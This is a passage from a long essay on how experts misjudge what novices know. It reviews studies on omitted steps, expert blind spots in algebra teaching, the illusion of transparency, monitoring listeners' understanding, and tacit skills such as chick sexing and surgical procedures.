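With five steps, she thinks he will probably follow, but he probably won't. The numbers are invented, and real figures would be less extreme because real steps are not independent. Someone who knows what a cache is has probably also learned how long a database takes. But the table shows why an expert who only slightly overestimates how likely her listeners are to know each fact can still give a long argument that most of them can't follow.

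Yudkowsky also proposes an evolutionary cause. He argues that humans evolved in bands of at most 200 people, without writing, where everyone shared the same background knowledge. Someone who had found an oasis had to say where it was, but not what an oasis is or why water is good to drink. So people came to expect that listeners need only about one step of explanation. This is speculation, and it probably exaggerates how much such a band had in common, since a skilled tracker or healer would have known things that took years to teach. The claim that people underestimate how much explanation others need doesn't depend on this account, because fluency misattribution or a failure to suppress what one knows could produce the same error.

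The evidence that experts omit steps comes largely from teaching. Feldon (2007), in *Implications of research on expertise for curriculum and pedagogy*, reviewed studies of teaching materials based on strategies that experts described from memory. The descriptions contained errors and omissions that held students back. Instruction worked better when it was based on structured methods such as cognitive task analysis, in which an interviewer takes the expert through a task and asks about each decision.

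This seems to conflict with Hinds's study, in which experts listed as many steps as beginners. The tasks probably account for the difference. Every step on a phone is a key press, so an expert can go through the procedure in her head and count. When the programmer reads a log, most of the steps are things she notices or rules out, and nothing outside her head marks where one ends and the next begins. She may be unable to recall some of them.

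### Words left undefined

An undefined word is one kind of missing step, and it is easy to fix. If the programmer says "the cache, where the shop keeps copies of its prices", a newcomer who doesn't know the word learns it, and one who already knows it loses about two seconds.

Speakers who are unsure whether a listener knows a name often give both the name and a description, which also gives the listener some evidence of what the speaker knows. *What's in a Name?* describes experiments in which some participants became experts on the names of unfamiliar creatures and runes. Each expert judged which of these names a partner knew, before and after playing a game with that partner. The experts used their partners' choice of words to improve their estimates of which names they shared.

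A programmer who explains a term only when she doubts that readers know it will miss some that need explaining, because the curse of knowledge removes that doubt. She would explain a word she learned last week, but she is least likely to explain the words she has used longest. She could avoid this by describing every technical term the first time she uses it, even when it seems unnecessary.

An expert can define or avoid a technical term only if she recognizes it as technical. Programmers call a cache entry "dirty" if it holds a change that hasn't yet been copied to the main store. A newcomer who hears that the cache is full of dirty entries will think they are damaged. An unfamiliar word would give him a reason to ask, but he thinks he understands "dirty", so he won't, and the programmer may not notice that she has used a special term.

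### Teachers who expect equations to be easy

So far the expert has had the right route in mind and misjudged how much of it the novice could manage. She may also be wrong about which route the novice will take. The best-known evidence comes from school algebra, where the same problem can appear in several forms. Here is an invented example:

- As a story: a waiter works four hours, adds his $20 in tips to his wages and finds that he has earned $68. What is his hourly wage?
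- As a word equation: multiply a number by 4, add 20, and the result is 68. What is the number?
- As a symbolic equation: 4x + 20 = 68. What is x?

In *Teachers’ and Researchers’ Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, Nathan and Koedinger (2000) asked mathematics teachers and education researchers to rank algebra problems in three forms, including story problems and symbolic equations, by difficulty. They then compared the rankings with algebra students' performance. About three quarters of the 67 teachers expected the symbolic equations to be easiest, but students found them hardest, even though the problems were matched across the three forms. Many of the teachers reasoned that students must master symbols before they can solve story problems, and saw equations as more straightforward.

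The students' solutions show why the teachers were wrong. A mathematician solves the waiter's story by first turning it into an equation, so for her the story takes more work than the equation alone. Many students never write an equation. They subtract $20 from $68, divide the remaining $48 by four and get $12. Others try different wages until one fits. The story helps them because they know what tips and wages are and can see which calculation makes sense. The equation gives them no such help, and they first have to know that "4x" means four times x.

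Nathan and Petrosino (2003), in *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, then tested whether people who know more mathematics are more likely to make this mistake. Among 48 trainee secondary school teachers, those with more advanced mathematics education were more likely to see symbolic reasoning as a prerequisite for word equations and story problems, regardless of their programme or what they planned to teach. Nathan and Petrosino attribute this to an "expert blind spot", in which people who know a subject well tend to expect learning to follow the subject's structure, though learners may come to it in a different order.

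In the terms Tullis and Feder use for their trivia experiments, the blind spot is a fault of resolution (judging which problems are harder) rather than calibration (judging how hard they are overall). Someone who only ranks problems doesn't estimate how many students will solve them, so her ranking can't show whether she expects too much of students overall. It does show that she has the order wrong. She may therefore start with an equation, thinking it simpler, for a student who would have understood the word problem about the waiter.

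The algebra result also differs from the trivia experiments, where people who had seen the answers were sometimes better at telling hard questions from easy ones. Knowing the answer to a trivia question doesn't change the novice's task, which is to remember it. In algebra, expertise replaces one method of solving a problem with another, so an expert judging a problem's difficulty imagines a beginner using the expert's method.

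A rival explanation, which doesn't involve expertise directly, is that teachers may have absorbed their view of difficulty from the textbooks they learned and taught from. Nathan and Koedinger found that teachers' predictions closely matched a view implicit in textbooks, which put symbolic problems before stories. People who have taken more mathematics courses have also spent more time with mathematics textbooks, so Nathan and Petrosino's result fits this explanation as well as their own. Their study cannot settle which is right, because it had only 48 participants and compared people who had chosen different amounts of mathematics.

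The two explanations may overlap, since people who know a great deal of mathematics write the textbooks. The New Math, a reform of American school mathematics around the 1960s, was a similar case. Mathematicians designed it around the subject's logical foundations, expecting that pupils who saw the foundations would understand the mathematics built on them, but many pupils did not. A blind spot in the designers is one plausible reason, though a reform of that size can fail for many reasons at once.

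The size of the error also seems to depend on the problem, rather than being fixed for each expert. According to its subtitle, *Expert Blind Spot in Pre-Service and In-Service Mathematics Teachers* found that task design affected how far teachers overestimated novices. A sensible guess is that experts misjudge novices most when their own method differs most from a beginner's.

### What abstract instructions are good for

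An expert who leaves out concrete detail is not always making a mistake. Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001), in *Bothered by Abstraction*, had experts and beginners write instructions for wiring an electronic circuit. The experts made more abstract statements and fewer concrete ones than the beginners did. A beginner might write, "Run the red wire from the battery to the left side of the lamp," where an expert would write, "Complete the circuit through the lamp."

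Novices then worked from the instructions. Those taught by beginners did better than those taught by experts on the circuit the instructions covered. When the novices then got a different task of the same general kind, those taught by experts did better.

Both results make sense given how much of each set of instructions still applies when the circuit changes. The new circuit may have no place for the red wire, so a novice who followed the beginner's directions has learned little that still helps. The idea that current needs a complete path through the lamp applies to any circuit, but it was harder to use the first time because the novice had to work out which wire would complete the path.

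The study compares teachers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of abstraction. Experts' instructions may have helped with the new task for other reasons, such as being more correct. But the result does show that recent beginners aren't always better than experts at explaining. A test given right after the lesson, on the same example, will tend to favour the beginner's teaching.

What the programmer should tell the newcomer depends on the faults he will face. If the same fault will return every month until someone repairs it properly, "restart the cache on server three" is an excellent instruction. If next month's fault will be different, he is better off knowing that a reply that arrives faster than its supposed source could send it must have come from somewhere else. That principle would also help him with a stale search page or a web browser showing an old picture. She could give him both,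 using the two-millisecond replies as the example. Her original answer, "It looked like a caching problem," was too abstract to tell him what to do and contained no principle he could apply elsewhere.

### Whether experience with learners helps

Nathan and Petrosino's participants were still training and had taught little or not at all, which might suggest that expertise causes trouble only until a person has spent some time with learners. *Moving from Novice to Expertise and Its Implications for Instruction* (Persky and Robinson, 2017), written for people who train pharmacists, seems to support this by treating expertise in teaching as separate from expertise in the subject. On that view, the programmer is an expert in faults but a novice at explaining them, and she needs practice explaining.

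The algebra research doesn't straightforwardly support this, because the 67 teachers who ranked the problems were already teaching. In *An investigation of teachers' beliefs of students' algebra development* (2000), Nathan and Koedinger gave a similar ranking task to 105 elementary, middle and high school teachers. The high school teachers made the worst predictions and the middle school teachers made the best. High school teachers generally have the most training in mathematics, and they had plenty of students to learn from. Middle school teachers see pupils as they move from arithmetic towards algebra, so they see how pupils solve such problems before being taught to use equations.

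A high school classroom may even make this mistake harder to notice. If the textbook puts equations first, a teacher rarely sees how her students would have handled story problems without them. When a student fails at a story problem later in the chapter, she can conclude that he hasn't mastered equations yet, which fits what she already believed. To discover the mistake, she would have to give the same problem in both forms and compare the results, as the researchers did.

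Experience with the particular people being helped does appear to make a difference. Carpenter and colleagues reported in 1988 that teachers understood and predicted students' strategies better from their own students' work than from videos of unfamiliar students. Similarly, in the helpdesk study by Wittwer and colleagues, experts explained better once they had accurate information about the client. The 1988 finding suggests that much of what a good teacher knows about learners is specific to her current students, so she may have to start again with the next class.

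Expertise by itself makes people worse at judging what a novice will find hard. The strongest evidence is Hinds's second study, which varied expertise and kept the rest the same. Expertise doesn't make every explanation worse, though, since experts' instructions prepared novices better for a new task. Years of teaching remove the error only if they show the teacher how learners go about a problem, which ordinary lessons may never do. The programmer has probably learned to mention how long a database takes if she has sat beside several newcomers while they tried to read a log, but she has learned nothing about them if she only told them that it looked like a caching problem and watched them nod.

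## How explainers judge whether they have been understood

An explainer can repair a bad explanation if she notices that it failed. When the programmer sees that the newcomer is lost, she can go back and say what a cache is, and her poor guess about what he knew will have wasted only a minute. But her own knowledge makes his confusion harder to notice. Her six words sound complete to her, so she is ready to take a nod as proof that he understood.

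### Tapping out a song

The best-known demonstration of this problem is a game in Elizabeth Newton's Stanford doctoral dissertation, *The rocky road from actions to intentions* (1990). One player tapped the rhythm of a well-known song, such as "Happy Birthday to You", on a table, and another tried to name it. The tappers also predicted how often the listeners would succeed. According to The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*, a popular retelling, the listeners named only three of the 120 songs tapped, or 2.5 percent. The tappers' prediction is usually quoted as 50 percent.

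Most people know the study only from retellings, and it has no well-known replication, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The game is also an extreme case, because knocks have no pitch or words and mark when a note starts but not how long it lasts. In ordinary speech a listener has much more information, and a speaker's overestimate is unlikely to be anywhere near this large.

The tapper misjudges the listener because she hears the tune in her head while she knocks and can't switch it off to find out what the knocks sound like alone. If she had assumed the listener knew everything she did, she would have predicted 100 percent success. On the usual figures, her prediction was about halfway between 100 percent and the actual rate, which gives a bias weight, w, of roughly 0.5. The programmer is in a similar position when she says "It looked like a caching problem," because she remembers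 the two-millisecond replies as she speaks, while the newcomer hears only the sentence.

### The illusion of transparency

People also overestimate how well others can tell what they are thinking or feeling. Thomas Gilovich, Kenneth Savitsky and Victoria Medvec described this tendency, called the illusion of transparency, in a 1998 paper. In one of their experiments, people who lied to a small audience expected about half of it to catch them, but only about a quarter did. The illusion resembles the curse of knowledge, except that the knowledge others lack is about the person's own state of mind.

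A speaker's meaning is also part of her state of mind, so the illusion can affect anyone who explains something. Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly tested this in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002). Speakers said ambiguous sentences aloud and tried to convey one particular meaning. In "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", for example, either person could be on the bicycle. The speakers thought listeners had understood them 72 percent of the time, but the actual figure was 61 percent.

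The eleven-point gap does not show how lopsided the speakers' errors were. Speakers thought they had succeeded in 46 percent of the cases where the listener had misunderstood, but thought they had failed in only 12 percent of the cases where the listener had understood. Missed failures matter because an explainer who thinks she has been understood has no reason to try again. According to the University of Chicago Chronicle, the speakers still believed that their intonation had conveyed the meaning even after a warning.

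The curse of knowledge seems an obvious cause, but something about being the speaker must matter as well. The speaker knows what she means and may hear a telling pause after "woman" that the listener doesn't. Keysar and Henly also tested overhearers, who knew the intended meaning, as the speaker did, and listened to her say the sentence. They didn't systematically overestimate how well she had done.

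According to the Chronicle, Keysar suggests that speakers overestimate how well they are understood because of an illusion of control. Just as people who pick their own lottery numbers feel that they have a better chance of winning, speakers who choose their own tone of voice feel that it will have the effect they want. This fits the finding that speakers overestimated themselves more often when the structure of a sentence was ambiguous than when a single word was, apparently because they realized that no intonation could show a listener which sense of a word they meant.

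If the overhearer result is right, a colleague who also knows about the cache and only listens to the explanation may judge better than the programmer whether it was understood. The result rests on a single comparison, though, and the informed students in the earnings and photograph experiments made biased estimates without explaining anything. But those students were judging what people would work out unaided, while the overhearers were judging a message they had just heard.

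In a 2005 study, Justin Kruger and colleagues had people send each other serious and sarcastic statements, either by email or by voice. Senders expected recipients to recognize the tone about 78 percent of the time in both cases. Recipients did so 73 percent of the time by voice but only 56 percent by email, where guessing would have given them 50 percent. Senders were nearly right about speech, but they did not lower their expectations for email, where recipients could not hear their voices.

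Explanations often depend on emphasis, though rarely on sarcasm. Suppose the programmer messages the newcomer, "You probably shouldn't restart the database." She means this as a polite "never", but he may read it as mild advice and see no reason to ask.

### When the listener is wrong as well

A listener who is lost can say so only if he realizes it, and listeners also overestimate their own understanding. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022) measured this overestimation in both speakers and listeners. In 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers sitting back to back, one person said twelve ambiguous phrases, trying to convey one of four listed meanings for each. For "What have you been up to?", the speaker might have to sound suspicious that the listener was planning a surprise, or angry that he was half an hour late. Both then judged whether the listener had picked the right meaning. Afterwards,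 120 Americans who knew no Chinese heard recordings of the same speakers and chose among the same meanings in English.

| | Listener spoke Mandarin | Listener knew no Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Listener picked the right meaning | 44% | 35% |
| Listener believed so | 85% | 65% |
| Speaker believed so | 70% | 50% |
| Listener was wrong although both believed he was right | 48% of such cases | 58% of such cases |

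The American listeners did slightly better than the 25 percent expected from guessing, probably because some features of intonation are similar across languages, but they believed they had done far better. The speakers expected the Americans to understand less than their Mandarin-speaking partners, but they underestimated the difference.

When speaker and listener shared a language, both believed they had succeeded on 61 percent of the phrases. They were wrong in 48 percent of those cases, so about three phrases in ten were misunderstood without either person noticing. Nobody asks a question in that situation. Their confidence would not have been a reliable warning either, because it correlated only weakly with accuracy, at 0.17 for the listeners and 0.23 for the speakers.

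The gaps in the table are only a rough measure of overconfidence, because people had to answer yes or no. A listener who thought he had a 60 percent chance of being right each time would answer yes every time, and the researchers would record him as claiming to be always right. But a listener who realized he was right less than half the time would mostly have answered no, so 85 percent is still far too high.

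The curse of knowledge can't explain the listeners' half of this double illusion, since they didn't know the intended meaning. More recent work suggests that partial familiarity is one cause. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, Italians overestimated their understanding of a speaker's intention more when they heard Spanish, which resembles Italian, than when they heard a dialect of Chinese. They presumably recognized many of the Spanish words and mistook this for understanding the point. A newcomer who has often heard words like "cache" and "server" may make the same mistake, and he would be more likely to ask a question if the programmer's terms were all new to him.

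How much of this carries over to conversation is less certain. The phrases were ambiguous by design, and the listeners had no context and couldn't ask questions, so misunderstanding was much more likely than usual. On the other hand, everyone knew the phrases were ambiguous, whereas nobody warns people about ambiguity in ordinary conversation.

*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* cites some evidence from real conversations, in a 2010 study by Chang and colleagues of hospital interns handing their patients over to the next shift. For 60 percent of the patients, the incoming intern did not identify the information that the departing intern considered most important, yet both thought the handover had gone well. The interns were trained and had good reason to be careful, and the listener could interrupt. Some of the disagreement may have been about priorities, though, because an intern can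 understand a piece of information and still think something else matters more.

### What a live listener changes

Being able to respond does help, and Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, measured how much. They gave one student, the director, a small model of six to eight large Lego blocks to describe to another student, the builder, who had to copy it without seeing it. Twenty-eight pairs built ten models each while they talked. In half of the pairs the director could see the builder's blocks, and in the other half a low barrier hid them. Ten more directors recorded their instructions, and other students built from the tapes about a week later.

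| How the pair worked | Time to build a model | Models with a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Live, director sees the blocks | 90 seconds | 5 of 140 |
| Live, barrier hides the blocks | 194 seconds | 7 of 140 |
| From a recording | 245 seconds | 39 of 100 |

The directors who made recordings could study the model for as long as they liked before starting, and their builders could stop and rewind the tape. Despite these advantages, which speakers seldom have, the most accurate of these pairs did only as well as the least accurate live pair. One director's instructions led to mistakes in all ten models. When the researchers gave this tape to a second builder, he got nine wrong, so the instructions were probably at fault. A director with a live partner would have noticed the problem when the builder misplaced the first block.

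The live pairs made few mistakes whether or not the director could see the blocks. They worked faster when she could, because otherwise they had to establish in words what had happened on the table. In one exchange with the barrier in place, the director describes where a blue block should go, and the builder asks whether he means the yellow blocks closest to the green one, then mentions that the green block still isn't attached. In a pair without the barrier, the director asks for a short blue block, sees her partner silently pick one up, and goes straight on to where it belongs. For one model that Clark and Krych analyzed closely, pairs with the barrier spent 21 percent of their time checking whether a block was in the right place, compared with 5 percent for pairs without it.

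Builders also made themselves understood by holding up a block and waiting for the director to approve it, or by holding it just above the place where they thought it belonged. These two gestures made up about 60 percent of the builders' recorded hand actions. Directors often changed a sentence halfway through in response. A builder could therefore show a wrong guess before acting on it, and the director could correct it within a second or two.

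Clark and Krych also varied whether the partners could see each other's faces, which made no difference on any of their measures. Explainers may therefore gain little from watching for nods. While explaining, the programmer would probably learn more from watching the newcomer's screen than his face. A puzzled look may be more useful when there is nothing else to watch, as in a conversation about an abstract idea, but the Lego task didn't test that.

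In the 1989 earnings experiment, by contrast, learning what the uninformed group had actually predicted made no reliable difference to later estimates. A director who sees a block in the wrong place only has to correct this builder about this block, without becoming a better judge of builders in general. Live feedback can therefore repair an explanation even if the explainer's view of her listeners is as biased as before, and she may well start her next explanation with the same mistake.

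### How well tutors track a pupil

A pupil's misunderstanding may not be obvious to the person explaining. One-to-one tutors have the best chance of noticing it, because they can ask whatever they like and have no other pupils to attend to. In *Can Tutors Monitor Students' Understanding Accurately?* (2004), Michelene Chi, Stephanie Siler and Heisawn Jeong found that tutors had some success in judging how much of the correct account their pupils had grasped, but were very inaccurate about their pupils' mistaken beliefs.

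This makes sense if a tutor listens for the points on her own list. She can tell that the pupil has mentioned one and missed another, but she will have trouble noticing a belief that isn't on the list. In the example of the fast replies, the newcomer took speed as a sign of health. The programmer could find out that the newcomer doesn't know how long a database takes to reply, tell him, and never discover the belief that led him to suspect the wrong server. The newcomer may go on using that belief elsewhere.

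The natural check, asking "Do you understand?", can mislead explainers. In the 1990s, Arthur Graesser, Natalie Person and others studied tutoring sessions and found that the pupils who know more are often the ones who say no. It takes some knowledge of a subject to notice what one hasn't grasped. A tutor who trusts the answers may give extra time to the pupils who need it least.

### Having the listener use the explanation

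According to Clark and Krych, an explanation succeeds only if the listener notices that someone is speaking, identifies the words, understands what the speaker means by them, and takes up what she proposes. Evidence that he has managed one of these steps is also evidence that he has managed the earlier ones. A nod may show only that the newcomer heard her. If he repeats "a caching problem", he has identified the words. If he opens a new log and looks for replies that are too fast, he must have understood a good part of what she meant.

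Words of agreement are weak evidence partly because they can be ambiguous. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* describes a man named Y. Bassok who phoned a travel agent to reserve a ticket. When she asked for his first initial and surname, he said "Y", and she explained that she needed it for the reservation. He realized she had heard "why", told her that Y was his initial, and spelled out his surname, ending in O and K. She said "OK" and sent a ticket for Y. Bass. He had noticed the first misunderstanding because her answer made no sense, but "OK" was a sensible reply, so he had no reason to check it.

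The programmer should therefore give the newcomer a task that he would do differently if he had misunderstood. Another log with the same fault on server three would be a poor choice, because he could restart the cache there without following the reasoning. She could instead give him a log in which server one sends the two-millisecond replies and the other servers reply at normal speed. If he has only memorized what she did, he will go to server three. If he still thinks that fast computers are healthy, he will rule out server one and look among the rest. Only a newcomer who has followed the argument has a good reason to pick server one. He might also pick it by luck, so she will learn more if he thinks aloud while he reads.

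A newcomer who passes this test by reading one log correctly may still fail on a search page with the same problem. He may also fail the test because he misread a line, even though he understood the explanation. If he fails, the programmer should ask what he was looking at before she explains everything again.

Writers can't watch their readers, so they are in the same position as the directors who recorded their instructions. Professional writers still seem to be understood, which Clark and Krych attribute to training and experience in revising. Experiments by Matthew Traxler and Morton Ann Gernsbacher in 1992 suggest that even a little feedback from readers helps. Writers described geometric figures, and readers tried to pick the right figure from each description. Writers who learned only how well their readers had done wrote clearer revisions.

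If the programmer writes a guide to reading the log, she could test it better by watching a newcomer use the draft to find a fault than by collecting scores. She would have to keep quiet while he works, because if she helps him past a difficult sentence, she is no longer testing the guide. Wherever he stops or goes wrong, she has probably left something out. She will then need a second newcomer to test the revised guide, since the first now knows what she meant.

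The programmer should perhaps avoid choosing a friend. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* cites earlier work in which speakers overestimated how well they had communicated, and did so even more with close friends than with strangers. She is likely to expect a friend to understand much more than a stranger would, though the friend may understand only slightly more.

These methods can show her where a listener gets stuck, so she can add a definition or a missing step. They help less if he asks why she noticed those two lines among thousands and she finds she doesn't know.

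## Expert skill that experts cannot put into words

The programmer noticed two fast replies among thousands of log lines but can't say why they caught her eye. Ten years ago she might have been able to explain, because she still worked through logs one rule at a time, reciting each one to herself. Practice has made her much faster but less able to put what she does into words. Part of her skill is now tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do but cannot state.

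### How practice removes steps

In *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, Anderson (1982) divides learning a mental skill into two main stages. In the first, the learner knows facts about the task and has to consult them to decide what to do. Summarizing the paper, Hambrick (1998) writes that learners at this stage make frequent errors, talk themselves through the task and use much of their working memory to rehearse the facts. In the second stage, the learner has routines that already contain the facts. Anderson wrote these routines as rules of the form "if this is the situation, do that".

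Two processes take the learner from facts to routines. Anderson calls them proceduralization, which writes a fact into a rule so that the learner no longer has to look it up, and composition, which merges a sequence of rules into one. Suppose the programmer started out knowing that a database needs at least 20 milliseconds to reply, and that she had three rules:

1. If a reply took less time than the database needs, conclude that it didn't come from the database.
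2. If a reply didn't come from the database, conclude that it came from the cache.
3. If the shop is showing old prices and some replies came from the cache, suspect the cache.

Proceduralization replaces "less time than the database needs" with "less than 20 milliseconds", so she no longer has to remember the figure separately. Composition then merges the three rules into one, which is to suspect the cache if the shop is showing old prices and some replies took less than 20 milliseconds.

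The merged rule gives the same answer sooner, but she no longer has the intermediate thought the newcomer needed, that the fast replies can't have come from the database. In Anderson's theory, people can report the facts and conclusions they are holding in mind but not the contents of their rules. She therefore has nothing to report between seeing the log and suspecting the cache.

Practice doesn't necessarily erase the facts an expert first learned. She may well be able to tell a newcomer how long a database takes to reply. But she no longer needs that fact to do her job, so she could forget it without her work getting worse. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) describe a similar change in people who learn from worked examples. At first, learners adapt an example from a textbook or from memory to each new problem. With repeated practice, they develop general rules and stop consulting the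 example.

Nobody can watch a person's rules merge, so this remains a theory of how a skill could become hard to report. It fits the common experience of typing a familiar password correctly but being unable to recite it without moving one's fingers. But it covers only skills that people first learned from facts or examples, and experts may have picked up some of what they know without anyone stating it.

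### Patterns that experts see at once

The best-known evidence about this other kind of expertise comes from chess. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master placed about 16 of the roughly two dozen pieces correctly, a good amateur about eight, and a beginner about four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others, so his advantage was not simply a better memory.

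Chase and Simon argued that the master saw groups of pieces where the beginner saw single ones. A castled king behind three pawns is four pieces to a beginner, but a master has seen the arrangement so often that he remembers it as a single unit. The players' timing supported this, since they tended to put down several related pieces quickly and then pause before the next group. The study tested only one player at each level, but many later experiments also found that masters have a large advantage with real positions. They found a small advantage with random positions too, perhaps because even a random board sometimes contains a familiar group.

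An expert who recognizes a group as a whole doesn't have to think about its parts, which makes the parts hard to mention. The programmer may see "two very short times, close together, same server" as one thing, as a chess master sees a castled king. If she had formed this pattern by merging rules she once knew in words, she might find those rules in her old notes, but she won't find the pattern there if she absorbed it from thousands of logs.

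### What it means to know more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up such cases in his 1966 book *The Tacit Dimension* when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out a face they know among a thousand others, but usually can't say how. Polanyi thought they rely on the features to see the face, and so pay no attention to the features themselves.

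His remark could mean at least three things about a piece of knowledge:

- **Not stated so far.** She hasn't put it into words, but she could if she had time or somebody asked the right question.
- **Not statable by this person.** She can't put it into words however hard she tries, but somebody who studied her might.
- **Not statable by anyone.** Neither she nor any observer could put it into words.

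Polanyi considered an objection to his claim that we know more than we can tell. Police can give a witness pictures of noses, mouths and other features, and she can assemble the face she saw, communicating much of what she supposedly couldn't tell. Polanyi replied that she still knew more than she could tell before the police gave her the pictures. That is true, but it shows only that she hadn't yet told it, not that she couldn't. He added that she can't say how she matches the nose she remembers to the nose in the picture. This is a better point, though it applies to any explanation, since someone who explains one step can always be asked how they performed a smaller one.

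People also disagree about what counts as telling. Polanyi pointed out that a cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers to that side, along a curve that depends on his speed and how far he is leaning. A physicist can write this as a formula, but nobody has ever learned to ride from it. Cycling can't be told if telling means passing on a skill by words alone, but much of it can if telling means stating what the skilled person responds to and how. Explaining one's own thinking requires only the second kind of telling. A new programmer wants to know what an experienced one noticed, even if he will need months of practice before he notices it as quickly.

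No one can prove that a piece of knowledge is impossible to put into words, because someone may still find the words. But researchers can disprove such a claim by finding them, as Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar did for a skill that people often cited as an example of knowledge that can't be put into words.

### Sorting chicks

Hatcheries that sell eggs want to separate male chicks from females before spending money to feed the males. A professional sexer gently presses open the chick's vent, looks for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead, and drops the bird into one of two trays. The best sort about 1,000 an hour and get more than 98 percent right. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that in many cases professional sexers claim to have no idea how they decide. One sexer, quoted in The Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*, remembered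 a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, started from 18 photographs that a poultry scientist had published in 1941. Biederman had looked at them on and off for almost twenty years without working out what distinguished the males. The two researchers then watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sorted 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each photograph. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bump there was usually convex in males and flat or concave in females. They drew the difference, and Carlson agreed that it distinguished the sexes.

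They turned this into a sheet of instructions that took about a minute to read. It described where to find the bump and how it looks: round like a ball or a watermelon in males, and either flattish or pointed like an upside-down pine tree in females. Students and staff with no experience of chicks sorted the photographs once, read the sheet, and sorted them again in a different order. Nobody told them which answers had been right. Five professionals with an average of 24 years' experience sorted the same photographs. Guessing would have got half the photographs right.

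| Who sorted the photographs | Correct | Correct if each type appeared as often as in real flocks |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before the instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after the instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Sixteen other novices sorted the photographs twice without the sheet. Their scores fell from 59 percent to 54 percent, so a second look alone didn't help. They were all at a different university from those who read the sheet, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is hard to see how that difference could have raised the first group's scores by 23 points within a few minutes.

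The experiment tested people on photographs, so it doesn't show that a minute's reading makes anyone a better sexer than a professional. The photographs showed rare and difficult types, and in some of them the shading or angle misrepresented the shape. Professionals normally work on a live chick, where they can press on the bump and watch how its shape changes. They also need a skilled grip, which the sheet didn't teach.

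The novices would be of little use to a hatchery anyway. Biederman and Shiffrar mention one that paid a cent for each chick sorted correctly and charged 35 cents for each mistake. At those rates, a sexer has to get more than 97.2 percent right to earn anything. Someone who sorted 89.8 percent of live chicks correctly would owe the hatchery about $27 for every thousand. The sexers said they reached 95 percent within about two and a half months but needed an average of 3.3 years to reach their best. They said this was largely because they had to learn rare types on which the usual difference doesn't show.

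The sexer's colleague may have meant the rare types when he said there was nothing there. The instruction doesn't cover them, so some of the skill remains unstated. Biederman and Shiffrar expected people to learn the rare types much faster from an album with the important features marked. They didn't test this, but if they are right, pictures and arrows could convey much of the unstated skill where words are awkward.

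What sexers see in the common types can therefore be put into words, probably even by the sexers themselves. Carlson could circle the right spot, and some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy". Yet none of those interviewed remembered seeing a simple diagram in training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results. Much of the knowledge had stayed unstated partly because nobody had needed to state it.

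Like the programmer's ready-made lesson on caches, the sheet is clearly useful but may only partly describe how the sexers really decide. Before reading it, novices made quite different mistakes from the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores across the photographs rose from 0.21 before the novices read the sheet to 0.82 afterwards, which suggests that both groups were then judging by the shape of the bump. But a misleading photograph would also fool everyone who looked at the shape, whatever else they knew, and all five professionals got the same distorted picture wrong. They also said that they matched birds to types they had learned, which the sheet doesn't mention.

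Biederman and Shiffrar think beginners struggle with such tasks because they don't know where to look or what to look for. In their second example, from military training, someone comparing drawings of seven tanks from NATO and the Warsaw Pact may see no pattern until he learns that the rear of the turret is completely rounded on every Warsaw Pact tank. A colleague could help the programmer in a similar way by noticing that she always stops scrolling at the column of response times. That would show where to look, even if the programmer had never been aware of looking there.

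### What surgeons leave out

Chick sexing repeats a single decision, but most expert work is a long sequence of actions and decisions, so researchers can count how much an expert leaves out when explaining it. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) did this for a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation in which a surgeon opens the airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed three experts teaching the procedure and compared what they said with a list of 46 steps drawn from interviews with surgeons.

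| Kind of step | Number on the list | Average number left out |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The surgeons explained how to perform only 13 percent of the actions on the list. They left out a larger share of the decisions than of the actions, although the exact percentage means little because the list had only five decisions. A trainee can pick up an omitted action by watching the teacher's hands, but he can't see her decision not to do something.

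The experts may have left steps out because they assumed trainees already knew them, which would be another case of the curse of knowledge. This is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the same three surgeons mentioned few additional steps when they later described the operation to an interviewer. Before any prompting, they mentioned an average of 20 of the 46 steps, while the figures for their lessons add up to about 18. If they had been leaving out what they thought trainees knew, they should have mentioned many more steps to someone who wanted a complete account. With prompting, they reached 31.

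The surgeons had left out eleven steps that they could state when prompted. The other fifteen are harder to explain. Some may have become so automatic that the surgeons couldn't describe them even when asked. But the list combined several surgeons' knowledge, and one surgeon may not use a step that another considers essential. A teacher may also have shown an action during the lessons without describing it. Surgeons in training also leave out steps when they describe an operation, probably because operating takes all their attention, so an omission alone doesn't prove that a skill has become automatic.

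### Getting the steps back

The interviewers used cognitive task analysis, the structured interviewing method discussed in Feldon's review of teaching materials. The interviewer typically asks what the expert noticed and decided at each point, and what would have made her do something else. Some interviewers start with a recording. For *Developing Cognitive Task Analysis–based Educational Videos for Basic Surgical Skills*, researchers filmed three plastic surgeons performing and describing five skills, then interviewed them with probing questions. Three medical students classified each step in the transcripts as an action, a decision or an assessment.

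A colleague could open the log from that morning, scroll to where the programmer stopped, and ask what would have made her look at the database instead. She might say, "If those replies had taken thirty milliseconds." Her explanation had left out that fact, and she couldn't have produced it when the newcomer asked how she knew what to do.

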